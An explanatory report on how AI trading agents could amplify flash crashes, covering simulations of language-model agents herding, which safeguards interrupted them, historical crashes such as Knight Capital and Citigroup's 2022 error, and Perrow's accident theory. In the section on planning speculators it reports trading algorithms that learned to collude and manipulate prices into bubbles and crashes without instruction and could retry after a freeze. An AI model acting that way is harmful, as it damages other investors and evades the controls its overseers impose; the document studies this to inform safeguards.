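The programs that traded in 2010, 2012 and 2016 followed rules that people had written. A trading agent built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, instead reads prices and news as text and replies with an order, without a list of rules to follow. Wang and Saxena (2026) report in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that the retail broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts for trading agents by September 2026. Builders tend to copy a few published designs, so many agents may share a model and a news feed. Wang and Saxena simulated a market to find out what happens when hundreds of such agents own the same share.

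### How three models traded

The first experiment measured how three language models, gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash, handle a single holding. Each model received 108 market descriptions, three times each. Each description listed the share's recent prices and the agent's holding of 300 shares, which it had either just bought or held at a 3% loss. Half also included a false report of bad news about the company.

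DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Nearly all of these orders were for the whole holding. Without the report, the models behaved less alike. Luna never traded. If its shares were already losing money, DeepSeek sold after a 6% fall in 89% of cases. Gemini often bought after a fall, but in up to a third of cases it sold shares that were losing money.

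Luna kept its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on two other false reports, which Wang and Saxena took from real hoaxes of 2013 and 2023. Its replies in 307 of those decisions included a statement that the item needed confirmation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold on the same two reports at least 90% of the time. But Luna was not reliably cautious, because it sold everything in every trial that used a false press release from 2000.

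### From a sale the market can absorb to a crash

The simulated market trades one stock, always worth $100 a share, and runs for an hour in one-second steps. "Value traders" buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, trading 80 shares a second for each dollar of difference. Each share of net selling lowers the price by 0.04 cents in calm conditions and by up to five times as much after a volatile minute. Wang and Saxena count a fall to at least 5% below $100 as a flash crash.

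Each setting added between 0 and 800 agents to the simulated market and was run 50 times. Every agent starts with 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes. That is how long a decision took in TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several model-driven analysts confer before a trade. The agents are simple rule-following software that draws each action from a table, so they buy or sell as often as the real models did in the same situation.

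In one test, a large seller unconnected with the agents sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The value traders buy 200 a second once the price is $2.50 too low, so without agents the price should settle at about $97.50. In the simulation, the market absorbed the sale, and the price fell by an average of 2.6%.

With 200 DeepSeek agents in the market, the same sale became a flash crash in 32% of runs, and with 300 it did so in 94%. The sale left the DeepSeek agents with losses, which led some agents to sell, and their selling caused losses for others. A falling market therefore led to more selling, as it had with the volume-linked selling rule of 2010. Gemini agents had a weaker effect, causing crashes in 58% of runs with 600 agents and 92% with 800. Luna agents made no difference because they did not trade on price changes alone.

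These percentages are less precise than they look, since each model gave only nine answers in each situation. When Wang and Saxena redrew those answers at random, the crash rate ranged from 40% to 100% for 300 DeepSeek agents and from 0% to 100% for 800 Gemini agents, so the Gemini result is close to uninformative. The effect also depended on a thin market. With twice as much buying from value traders, the average fall with 400 DeepSeek agents was only 2.2%.

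The false report caused crashes with fewer agents. The market crashed in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and all runs with 300 or more. Rates were similar for the other two models. Much of the difference comes from speed. Together, 400 agents owned 120,000 shares, the same number as the large seller, but they sold them in blocks of 300 within about four minutes instead of ten. The price fell by 9.6% on average, compared with 2.6% for the large seller.

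In the run that Wang and Saxena plotted, the price stayed at about $100 for four minutes after the false report, because the agents had not finished processing it. The price then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. A supervisor watching only the price would have lost four minutes in which every sale could still have been stopped.

Crashes were less common when agents acted on different schedules. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of runs, but 600 did so in 97%.

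### Which safeguards worked

Wang and Saxena then tested three safeguards with 400 agents. The table shows the average deepest fall, in percent, for DeepSeek agents. The last column is for a larger sale of 220,000 shares in five minutes, modelled on the 2010 flash crash.

| Safeguard | False report | Sale of 120,000 shares | Sale of 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
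| Agents without safeguards | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Fast order freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Hard limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Second source required for news | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |

The fast freeze stops the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall, without waiting for a language model to respond. Hard limits cap each holding at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position. These limits came too late in 6% of the false-report runs, because the agents sold before they had lost anything. Requiring a second source stopped the false report but did not help when agents were reacting to prices.

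The freeze worked so well partly because the simulated market is quiet. If normal movement includes only the built-in random noise, a fall of roughly 20 cents on a $100 share triggers the freeze, and a single agent's sale moves the calm price by 12 cents. Real share prices often move that much for no particular reason. Even in the simulation, the freeze halted 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times an hour when there was no shock.

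To test whether a freeze would trap investors in an overpriced share, Wang and Saxena cut the share's true value by 8%. Without safeguards, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners did worse than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

The hard limits halted an agent's trading without selling its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced them with stop-loss orders set at the same 3% loss, each sale triggered others, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Quicker agents were no safer either; DeepSeek agents that decided every minute deepened the 2010-sized fall to 35.9%.

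The trading pause that US exchanges now use for large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs with a false report. It starts when the price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price and the gap stayed too small to start a pause.

None of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed included a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. None of the seven with published code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. The US market access rule, which Knight Capital broke, requires brokers to have automatic limits. The comparison is a little harsh, since these seven are research prototypes that can't send an order to a broker without further programming.

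Wang and Saxena also had Luna make 10,003 live decisions at the simulated prices, and crashes were as frequent as with the table. The simulation is good evidence about how these agents' sales combine and which safeguards interrupt them, but much weaker evidence about how often real markets would crash or whether they would recover. The simulated value traders know the share is worth $100, and they never run out of money or withdraw. Buyers did withdraw in 2010 and 2016, so a real fall could be worse. But every agent owns the same share and most runs use a single model, so the simulation could also exaggerate the risk. The evidence supports little more than the view in *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, that flash crashes among such agents are "mechanistically plausible".

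### Language models choosing an intervention

An exchange or regulator might also ask a language model what to do about a crash. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market just before a large sale. The model could make a heavily indebted trader sell half of its holding early, or post a standing order to buy throughout the crash. The early sale helps most when the main danger is that lenders will force the trader to sell later, while the standing order helps most when market makers are about to withdraw.

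Some agents had to choose between two interventions using only a description of the market and data from a calm period. Others could first run up to eight experiments on a copy of the market. The simulator then ran both interventions on the original simulated market, so the researchers knew which was better and by how much.

Luna, one of the models that Wang and Saxena used, chose the better intervention in 30 of 48 cases without experiments, compared with about 24 expected from guessing. With experiments, it chose correctly in 37 cases, and the average cost of its mistakes fell by 57%. In a control condition, Luna received results from an unrelated market instead of its own experiments and chose correctly in 33 cases. The difference in cost between real and unrelated results was too uncertain to establish how much the evidence itself had helped Luna.

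Terra, another version of the same model, returned an empty reply in 110 of its 192 planned decisions. That is a serious fault in a system meant for emergencies, though it may result from the test's limits on reply length or another technical setting.

Lu and colleagues did not measure whether an agent could choose in time. The agent had advance notice of the crash, and the simulation paused until it answered, which the E-mini market would not have done in 2010. The results are more relevant to a regulator planning for a crash than to one responding during it, and they cover only one type of artificial market and two interventions.

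### Familiar bubbles

If agents built on different models made different mistakes, their orders would partly cancel out. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested for shared habits with a classic economics experiment in which human traders tend to produce bubbles. In most of their markets, 20 agents using the same language model traded a share over 20 rounds. The share paid an average of 0.7 units per round, and cash earned 5% interest, so the share was worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 units throughout.

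The average price across all the markets rose above 14 in the early rounds and then fell back. The agents expected recent price rises to continue, and they were quicker to sell shares that had gained than shares that had lost, as human investors often are. When prices were too high, the agents wrote more often in their plans about buying overpriced shares to resell.

The models behind the average differed very widely. GPT-4o Mini's prices were typically about 10 units away from the true value of 14, while DeepSeek V3 priced the share almost perfectly. Llama 3.1 70B produced one of the worst bubbles, but its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, produced almost none. These models are older than those Wang and Saxena used, and results evidently do not carry over from one generation to the next. Wang and Saxena's DeepSeek agents also sold losing shares after a large fall, nearly the reverse of the habit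 Ouyang and Sui found.

Instructions also changed how the agents traded. Ouyang and Sui reduced bubbles by telling agents to focus on the share's value, and enlarged them by encouraging agents to follow trends. Wang and Saxena saw a similar effect when they gave each agent one of five investor personalities, which made a fifth of the Luna agents trend followers. The sale of 120,000 shares then led to a crash in every run with 400 Luna agents, whereas before it had led to none.

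Ouyang and Sui's market collected all the orders in a round and traded them at one price, so it could not produce a crash within seconds. The models' training data probably also included accounts of this well-known experiment, and the models may have been reproducing the behavior of the human traders described there. That would matter for a theory of how the models work, but much less for the losses of someone who bought a share at twice its value.

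### Speculators that plan ahead

In all of these simulations, crashes and bubbles were side effects of how agents traded. Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and a colleague at Wharton have studied software that creates crashes and bubbles for profit. Goldstein (2026) described simulations of reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn the most profitable actions by trial and error. The algorithms found ways to collude and manipulate prices without being instructed to cooperate.

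The programs in the newer simulations also have a planning component, so they can accept a cost now for a larger gain later. In slides for the same European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) showed them buying aggressively together to create a bubble, then selling together, which led to a "crash-like reversal". According to Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the programs coordinate without communicating and settle on this destabilizing strategy when they can exploit heavy trading by trend-following investors.

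Trading software that causes a crash as part of a successful strategy for its owner counts as having persistent goals. Its programmers gave it only the aim of making money, but its trades are steps towards a later outcome. An order freeze might interrupt the selling, but the program would keep what it had learned and could presumably try again when trading resumed.

The Wharton simulations show that planning software can discover how to manipulate a market without being programmed to do so. They can't show how often this would happen in a real market, where firms replace their programs and trend followers who keep losing money may leave. The results also depend on the type of AI. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared algorithms that learn by trial and error with language models in a simulated investment fund. The learning algorithms coordinated well, but they withdrew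 too much money when there was a risk of default. The language models' beliefs varied more, so they coordinated less.

### The Bank of England's warnings

In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that AI agents responding similarly to the same prompts could amplify volatility when markets were under stress (Breeden, 2026). She added that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. Her most immediate concern is AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks.

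The Bank is running its own simulations with the BIS and the German central bank to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden also raised a market-wide kill switch for faulty AI models as a question to explore, not a proposal. By late November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was examining how large numbers of agents might respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

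Jonathan Hall, an external member of that committee, warned in November that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A year earlier, he had told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The two statements are compatible because the later one is about what such agents could do.

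Breeden said that relying on a "human in the loop for all agent actions" was unlikely to be realistic, and that more sophisticated governance and accountability might be necessary. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall had warned in a 2024 speech that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong. A head of trading who is responsible for an agent has a strong reason to set limits on it beforehand, but may still be unable to check each order.

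In Wang and Saxena's market, each agent makes only 15 decisions an hour for one investor, so the investor could in principle approve every order. But an investor who saw bad news and a proposal to sell 300 shares might well agree, without knowing that 399 other people were looking at the same proposal.

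## Why people acted too late or only in part

People were supervising the real markets in 2010, 2012 and 2016, and like that investor, each of them saw only part of what was happening. The table shows when they had a warning, when they acted and what ended each event. It separates the futures of 6 May 2010 from the individual shares, and adds a fourth accident for comparison. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London sold $1.4 billion of European shares by mistake. (Times are Eastern for the US events and British Summer Time for the other two.)

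| Event | First warning | Start of harm | Worst point | First human action | What stopped it | When the cause was known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mini, 2010 | None that anyone recognized | About 2:42 p.m. | 2:45:28 | No corrective action known before the low | Automatic five-second pause, then new buyers | September 2010, though economists still disagreed in 2019 |
| US shares, 2010 | The fall in the E-mini | About 2:42 p.m. | 2:47 for the Dow, 2:55 for some funds | Staff decided whether to restart software | Buyers returned; exchanges later cancelled the worst trades | September 2010 |
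| Knight, 2012 | 8:01 a.m., first of 97 e-mails | 9:30 | About 10:15 | Search for the fault, after 9:30 | Knight disabled the faulty program | Within days at Knight, October 2013 in public |
| Sterling, 2016 | None known | 00:07:00 | About 00:07:40 | No corrective action known before the low | Buy orders returned, for unknown reasons | Partly in 2017; trigger still unknown in June 2018 |
| Citigroup, 2022 | 8:56 a.m., 711 messages | 8:56:40 | By about 9:02 for share prices | 9:07, trader saw a wrong position | Trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30 | By 9:10 at Citigroup, May 2024 in public |

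### Where the time went

Response time has four parts: noticing a failure, finding its source, deciding what to do and acting. At Knight, people didn't notice the fault before it did harm. The SEC concluded that the firm could have prevented the accident with a procedure for monitoring the 97 e-mails. Once the market opened, senior staff saw the unwanted positions almost immediately.

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index lost 573 points in the five minutes to 2:47 p.m., according to the SEC. Anyone watching US share prices could see the fall, but a falling price is not in itself a sign of a fault. The market had been weak all day on news from Europe, and a trader who saw prices drop at 2:43 had to consider that others might have learned worse news.

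Finding the source in the futures market was practically impossible during the crash. More than 250 firms traded the E-mini in that hour, under more than 9,000 user names. CME's staff spent four days examining the trading records, including more than 3 million system messages from that hour, and found no anomalies in the participants' trading volumes or strategies. CME's chairman reported this to Congress on 11 May in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010). The exchange had an interest in finding nothing wrong, but the regulators later found no malfunctioning program either. If four days were not enough to find the source, nobody could have found it in the three and a half minutes of the steep fall, and in the sterling crash people had only about 40 seconds.

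Firms that traded individual shares only had to decide whether it was safe to resume trading, which was easier than working out what had caused the crash. Staff could decide in minutes, and some firms did resume, but by then Accenture had traded at one cent. People acted in time to restart software and, later, to cancel trades, but too late to prevent the worst prices.

Knight's staff had much more time to act, but they had poor information and no guidance on when they were allowed to disconnect the router, SMARS. Some of the bank staff trading sterling in Asia had limited authority to trade because their risk limits were low. At CME, no one had to decide during the crash whether to pause trading, because the pause was automatic under a rule written long before.

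Carrying out a decision was probably the quickest step in every case. Knight's staff were able to change the system while it was running during the 45 minutes, but they made the wrong change when they removed the new code from seven servers.

### Whether the markets were too fast for people

"Too fast for humans" is therefore a fair description of the sterling crash and of the last stage of the fall in futures. It is half true of the individual shares and wrong about Knight. Knight's computers sent orders far faster than anyone could read them, but its staff only had to disconnect one router, and they had 45 minutes to do it. If they had done so after ten minutes, the unwanted position would have been about $1.5 billion instead of $6.65 billion, assuming it grew at a steady pace.

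Some price moves are over before a person can react. Physicists working with Eric Hunsader of Nanex, who later analyzed Knight's trades, searched for such moves in US share prices from 2006 to 2011. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012; revised and published in a journal in 2013) defines a crash as a price ticking down at least ten times in a row and losing more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds, and a spike as the same move upward. The physicists found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or at least a dozen per trading day across the market. Events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000 milliseconds.

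They note that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realize that her king is in checkmate, and that in many activities people need about a second to notice something and respond physically. Among price moves lasting longer than a second, sizes closely followed a power law, in which moves become rarer at a steady rate as their size increases. When they included shorter moves, the pattern broke down at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. They inferred that below these durations machines alone set prices. In their model, jumps are frequent because very fast programs have to be simple, so many of them follow the same few strategies and trade in the same direction at the same time.

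This is weak evidence for a market run by machines alone. A change in the distribution of price moves doesn't show who traded, and the match with a grandmaster's reaction time could be a coincidence. Johnson and colleagues accepted that choosing between explanations might require data on the identity of trades and on how each exchange worked.

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, offered a much more ordinary explanation. They examined 5,140 mini flash crashes, from September to November 2008 and from May 2010, and traced about 68% of them to intermarket sweep orders. A broker normally has to trade at the best price on any US exchange. A sweep order lets the sender take all the orders on one exchange at worse and worse prices, if the sender also sends orders to trade at the best displayed price on every other exchange. The sender can ignore any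 further orders on those exchanges, even those at better prices than the sweep is getting.

On 7 October 2008, shares in Goldman Sachs fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. The fall consisted of 58 trades, the last 57 of which were marked as sweep orders. One large order sent by a person could have produced all of them. The exchange's computers would still have executed it in under half a second, without any other program reacting.

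In the events that Golub and colleagues studied, sweep orders produced an average of 87% of the trades. For comparison, they cite a finding that these orders made up 32% of volume on 6 May 2010. Johnson and colleagues had argued against a regulatory cause because upward spikes were as common as crashes, and a rule aimed at falling prices would not explain the spikes. But traders can also buy with sweep orders, so the spikes don't count against Golub and colleagues' explanation. Their sample is limited because they chose the months with the most events and could not classify 28% of those events.

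Later evidence points to thin order books. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, applied the same definition to 100 heavily traded US shares and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. But 444 of the 2021 events occurred in American Airlines shares on one day, 28 January, when short sellers were rushing to buy shares back. The gap between buying and selling prices usually widened before an event began, and the largest price jumps occurred with little trading. Henrichs and colleagues argue that it does not matter whether fast programs, other software or people cancelled the missing orders.

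Nobody could intervene in such an event, but a single one usually does little damage. The Goldman Sachs crash involved 86,000 shares and a fall of $1.89, so the sellers lost at most about $163,000 compared with the starting price. Knight lost nearly 3,000 times as much by making bad trades repeatedly for three-quarters of an hour.

### Citigroup's mistaken sale

Citigroup's program sold shares at about two-thirds of the average pace at which Knight had built up its position, and the trader who had made the mistake stopped it within 14 minutes. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader meant to sell a basket, or set of shares traded together, worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion, in 349 stocks.

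The trader checked a field that should have shown the number of units multiplied by the price. A data feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled down. Most were soft blocks, which a trader may override, and the trader overrode all of them with one click. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of banks and large investment firms, reports 65 hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. These removed $248 billion from the order. A second pop-up gave the value of the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

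Citigroup's execution system rejected another $7 billion and began to sell the remainder with an algorithm that spread the sales over the rest of the day. Automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion after they had begun to trade. Another 42 orders, worth $24.6 billion, could still trade when the trader cancelled everything.

The teams responsible for monitoring the sale did not stop it. The usual team was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds and did not pass them on. As prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and read newswires to find the cause, without suspecting that it was their own firm. A third team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It got no reply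 and followed up four hours later.

The trader noticed the problem at 9:07 almost by accident, while checking that a junior colleague had recorded a client's trade, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. The risk screen showed a short position of $800 million that was growing rapidly, when it should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion in shares. The trader went back to the order, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30.

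Noticing the problem took about ten minutes, and the other three parts of the response took three and a half minutes in total. The trader could diagnose the problem quickly by comparing the order with the intended one, and could cancel it without anyone's permission. Knight's staff had neither advantage. Citigroup lost $48 million, about a tenth of Knight's loss, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

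The cancellation came too late for many other investors. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, before the trader had noticed anything. The trader had time to act only because the algorithm was selling slowly. If it had sent the whole order to the exchanges at once, the sale could have been over by 9:07.

In 2010, the mutual fund company had nearly as long to act, about thirteen and a half minutes from the start of its E-mini sale to the low. But its program was selling the number of contracts the company intended, so comparing the order with the intended one would have revealed no mistake.

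### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in some systems, however carefully people run them. He classified systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one part's failure reaches the next before anyone can step in.

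Perrow thought people could usually manage a system with only one of these properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff have time to recover from surprises. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can foresee most of the ways it might fail. In a system with both, small failures will sooner or later combine into a disaster. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

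Knight's accident fits the description well. The firm moved Power Peg's counter in 2005 and reused its flag in 2012. Neither change would have done harm without the other, or if Knight had installed the new code on every server. Staff spread the fault when they tried to repair it, much as the operators at Three Mile Island, misled by an instrument, cut the flow of emergency cooling water. Knight also had no control between its router and the exchanges that could block a bad order.

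Knight and Citigroup each lacked a safeguard that another part of the same firm was already using. The SEC found that other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing new code, but the SMARS group had none. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and the same block in London would have stopped the whole $444 billion order. These gaps look much more like poor management than a limit on what people can foresee.

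A defender of Perrow could reply that the missing check is always obvious afterwards. Before the accident, Knight's managers faced thousands of possible faults, and every new check makes a system more complicated. For example, Citigroup's 711 warnings buried the few that mattered. The reply partly answers the SEC's point about a second technician, who would have caught only this type of mistake. It is a much weaker argument against a limit on the firm's total position, which would have stopped the orders whatever their cause, even if nobody had predicted that an old flag would activate an old program.

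Perrow also described a dilemma about authority in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling requires immediate responses set in advance, but complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate. Knight could have met both needs by disconnecting SMARS first and then looking for the fault. A disconnected router sends no more orders, although the firm still has to deal with the shares it has bought. Nuclear plant operators have a harder choice because a reactor keeps producing heat after they shut it down.

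Perrow blamed most accidents on ordinary failures of equipment or management, so an accident at a badly run firm does not refute him. The Flash Crash is a fairer test because no one was in charge of the whole market, and many of its parts worked as intended. Trading firms' protective pauses removed buyers, and fast traders' resales raised trading volume, which sped up a sale whose pace was tied to that volume. These are the unplanned interactions he had in mind. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* included a similarly pessimistic prediction that nobody could eliminate the risk of another flash crash through regulation without "extreme measures that curtail innovation".

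CME's pause is evidence against the more pessimistic version of this view, because it loosened the coupling enough to interrupt a chain of stop-loss orders that nobody had diagnosed. Tight coupling is also not always harmful. If Menkveld and Yueshen are right, the collapse came when arbitrage stopped linking the E-mini to the stock market.

Perrow also claims that safety devices can themselves cause accidents. The automatic pause in sterling futures may be an example, though almost the only evidence that it did any harm is its timing.

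## What the price rebounds show and what they do not

People acted too late to prevent the worst prices in 2010 and 2016, but prices recovered anyway. The E-mini was back near its earlier level by 3:08 p.m., less than 23 minutes after its low. The pound recovered most of its loss within ten minutes. Salmon said in January 2017 that no systemic financial institution appeared to have lost a material amount in the sterling crash. Noss and colleagues reported heavier trading than usual the following day and only slightly wider gaps between buying and selling prices. They wrote that no such crash had yet done lasting harm to a market's functioning or stability.

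These facts support the argument that slow human responses matter much less if buyers correct the price. A price far below an asset's value offers a profit to anyone who buys, even if they don't know what went wrong. If enough of them buy, the price can recover before any supervisor has found the fault. Salmon still wanted central banks to study how a future flash crash could have longer-lasting effects.

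### What the rebounds depended on

Someone who buys a share at $60 needs a reason to believe it is worth $100. In 2010 the reason was fairly clear, since nothing had happened to the companies between 2:40 and 2:47 p.m. On 23 April 2013, someone hacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House, which was even easier for traders to check. *The drift burst hypothesis* (Christensen, Oomen and Renò, 2020) shows that futures on US shares, the euro and crude oil fell sharply and soon recovered. If the report had been true, buyers would have had much less reason to return.

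The buyers also need money and a willingness to take risks. In 2010, high-frequency traders and market makers could absorb only a small part of the selling, so most of the buying had to come from other investors. A model that the economists Sanford Grossman and Merton Miller published in 1988 explains why such buyers demand a low price. As Christensen and colleagues present it, the return that market makers expect for taking on a large sale is

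*μ* = *s* × *γ* × *σ*² × *P* / (1 + *M*),

where *s* is the size of the sale, *γ* is the market makers' aversion to risk, *σ* is the volatility of the price, *P* is the initial price and *M* is the number of market makers competing for the order. If there are nine market makers and five withdraw, 1 + *M* falls from 10 to 5 and the expected return doubles. If the price also becomes twice as volatile, the return is eight times its original level. In this model, the rebound is the market makers' pay, and it comes from people who sold when they could not wait.

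For a price to rebound, buying also has to overtake selling. In *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018) simulated a seller modelled on the one in 2010. The price recovered once the seller had finished, because some traders had their own estimate of the asset's value and bought when the price was below it. The researchers write that there would have been no rebound without these traders. They stopped buying whenever the price moved more than 70 ticks within a minute.

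In the actual E-mini crash, the price began to recover before the selling ended, and the mutual fund company's program sold more than half its contracts while the price was rising. But a five-second pause in E-mini trading also gave buyers time to arrive. The pound is a better example of a market recovering by itself because nothing halted the spot market, though its recovery was less complete and it did not return to $1.26 that night.

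### Who pays for a rebound

Suppose one investor owns 100 shares priced at $100 each and has placed a stop-loss order. During a crash, the order sells the shares to a trading firm at $60 each. A second investor also owns 100 shares and does nothing. The table compares what each has gained or lost since before the crash, depending on where the price goes next.

| | Price stays at $60 | Price returns to $100 |
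|---|---|---|
| Investor whose stop-loss order sold at $60 | −$4,000 | −$4,000 |
| Investor who kept the shares | −$4,000 | $0 |
| Trading firm that bought at $60 | $0 | +$4,000 |

The rebound does not help the investor who sold at $60. If the price had stayed there, that investor would have been no worse off than the one who did nothing. Once the price returns to $100, the trading firm has gained the $4,000 the seller lost, and the $6,000 from the sale will buy back only 60 shares. A chart of the share price would not show this loss.

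The exchange could reverse the transfer by cancelling the trade, but the cutoff for cancellation in 2010 was a 60% price move, so a sale at 40% below the earlier price would have stood.

For the market as a whole, it is reasonable to say that redistribution is not damage, because the money still exists and the trading firm took a risk to earn it. This is much less reasonable if the loser had borrowed. If the investor had bought the shares with $4,000 of savings and a $6,000 loan, the sale would repay the lender and leave no money to buy back any shares.

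A return to normal prices can itself cause losses, as it did for Knight Capital. The firm's orders had distorted the prices at which it traded, so its positions lost value as those prices recovered. Nearly all the trades were not cancelled, and the firm could not absorb the loss without outside investors. Later movements in share prices could have reversed the loss only by luck.

### Falls that nobody calls flash crashes

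The crashes of 2010 and 2016 are known as flash crashes partly because prices recovered. A fall that does not reverse, such as the pound's 11% fall after the June 2016 referendum, is called something else, such as a correction or simply a crash. Some researchers include the rebound in their definitions. Paulin and colleagues cite one study that counts a 10% fall as a flash crash only if the price regains at least half of it. Under that definition, every flash crash at least partly recovers, however badly markets work.

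A recovery rate therefore has to come from a list of abrupt moves selected whether or not the price rebounded. Christensen and colleagues made such a list for six heavily traded futures contracts, covering 2010 to 2017 for the E-mini and 2012 to 2017 for the others. Over a few minutes, most of a price's small rises and falls normally cancel out. Every five seconds, the researchers divided the price's trend over about the last five minutes by its volatility over about the last 25. A high ratio means that the price is moving in one direction much more steadily than ordinary fluctuations would explain.

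They report reversals for two thresholds, and found 2,101 such moves, up or down, at the stricter one. They then compared the price change in the five minutes before each move's peak with the change in the five minutes after it.

| Futures contract | Abrupt moves | Share that turned back | Average part of the move regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mini | 202 | 71% | 36% |
| Ten-year US Treasury note | 46 | 72% | 29% |
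| Euro | 615 | 66% | 23% |
| Gold | 542 | 78% | 17% |
| Crude oil | 667 | 70% | 23% |
| Corn | 29 | 86% | 16% |
| All | 2,101 | 71% | 23% |

The share of a move that prices regained is more informative than the 71% reversal rate, because that rate counts even the smallest step back as a reversal, and a price moving at random would turn back about half the time. The share regained averaged less than a quarter. For the E-mini it falls from 36% to 20% without the strongest tenth of the moves, so a few extreme events account for much of the result.

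Prices recovered somewhat better after large falls. In a wider sample of 253 E-mini falls, prices dropped 0.70% in those deeper than average and then regained 0.17%, or about 24% of the loss. After the shallower falls, they regained about 18% of the loss. Recoveries were also stronger after falls with heavy trading, as one would expect if the sellers had been forced to sell.

Five minutes may be too short to judge a recovery, since the E-mini took much longer in 2010. But the researchers dated each event by the peak of their statistic, which probably favors reversals a little, because the peak tends to come later when a price keeps moving the same way.

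Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, studied much faster moves in individual shares. They applied nearly the same definition as Johnson and colleagues, but allowed two seconds for the move, and found 5,529 cases in S&P 500 companies during 2007 and 2008. Slightly more than half were upward. For each one they calculated the share of the move that the price had regained after *n* further trades:

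recovery = (price at the extreme − price after *n* trades) / (price at the extreme − price at the start).

If a share drops from $50 to $49 and then trades at $49.80, the recovery is 80%. About a quarter of the moves had recovered almost completely after a single trade. But fewer than 40% recovered completely within 100 trades, and about 30% had regained less than a fifth of the move. Many of these moves recovered much less than the famous cases, which rebounded almost completely.

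A price that stays down may still be right. The sample covers the worst months of the financial crisis, and financial companies averaged 33 of these moves each, compared with about five for health-care companies. There were good reasons for many bank shares to fall in the autumn of 2008. A hundred trades in a busy share can also take very little time, so some prices may have recovered after the researchers stopped counting. Both studies are good evidence that abrupt moves often fail to reverse quickly, but they cannot establish how often markets correct a mistaken price, because the researchers had no separate measure of the right price.

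### How a crash could spread to funds that borrow

Rebounds need buyers with capital, and a crash can turn those buyers into sellers. Investment funds often borrow to buy more than they could with their own money. Their leverage is the value of what they hold divided by their own capital, and lenders limit it. A fund with $1 million of its own and leverage of 3 holds $3 million of assets. If prices fall 10%, it has $2.7 million of assets and $700,000 of capital, so its leverage rises to almost 3.9. To get back to 3, it must sell $600,000 of assets, or 22% of what it has left, while prices are low. A fund that started with leverage of 1.5 would have to sell only about 6% to get back to 1.5.

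Paulin and colleagues simulated 50 such funds that owned overlapping selections of 50 assets. In the simulation, a large seller crashed one asset. The funds' forced sales then pushed down other assets, which caused losses at other funds. The chance of a collapse rose from almost zero to almost certain over a narrow range of leverage. In one set of runs, the system was usually stable at leverage of 1.5 and usually unstable at 3. In their tests of leverage and capital, every fund failed whenever more than 5% did.

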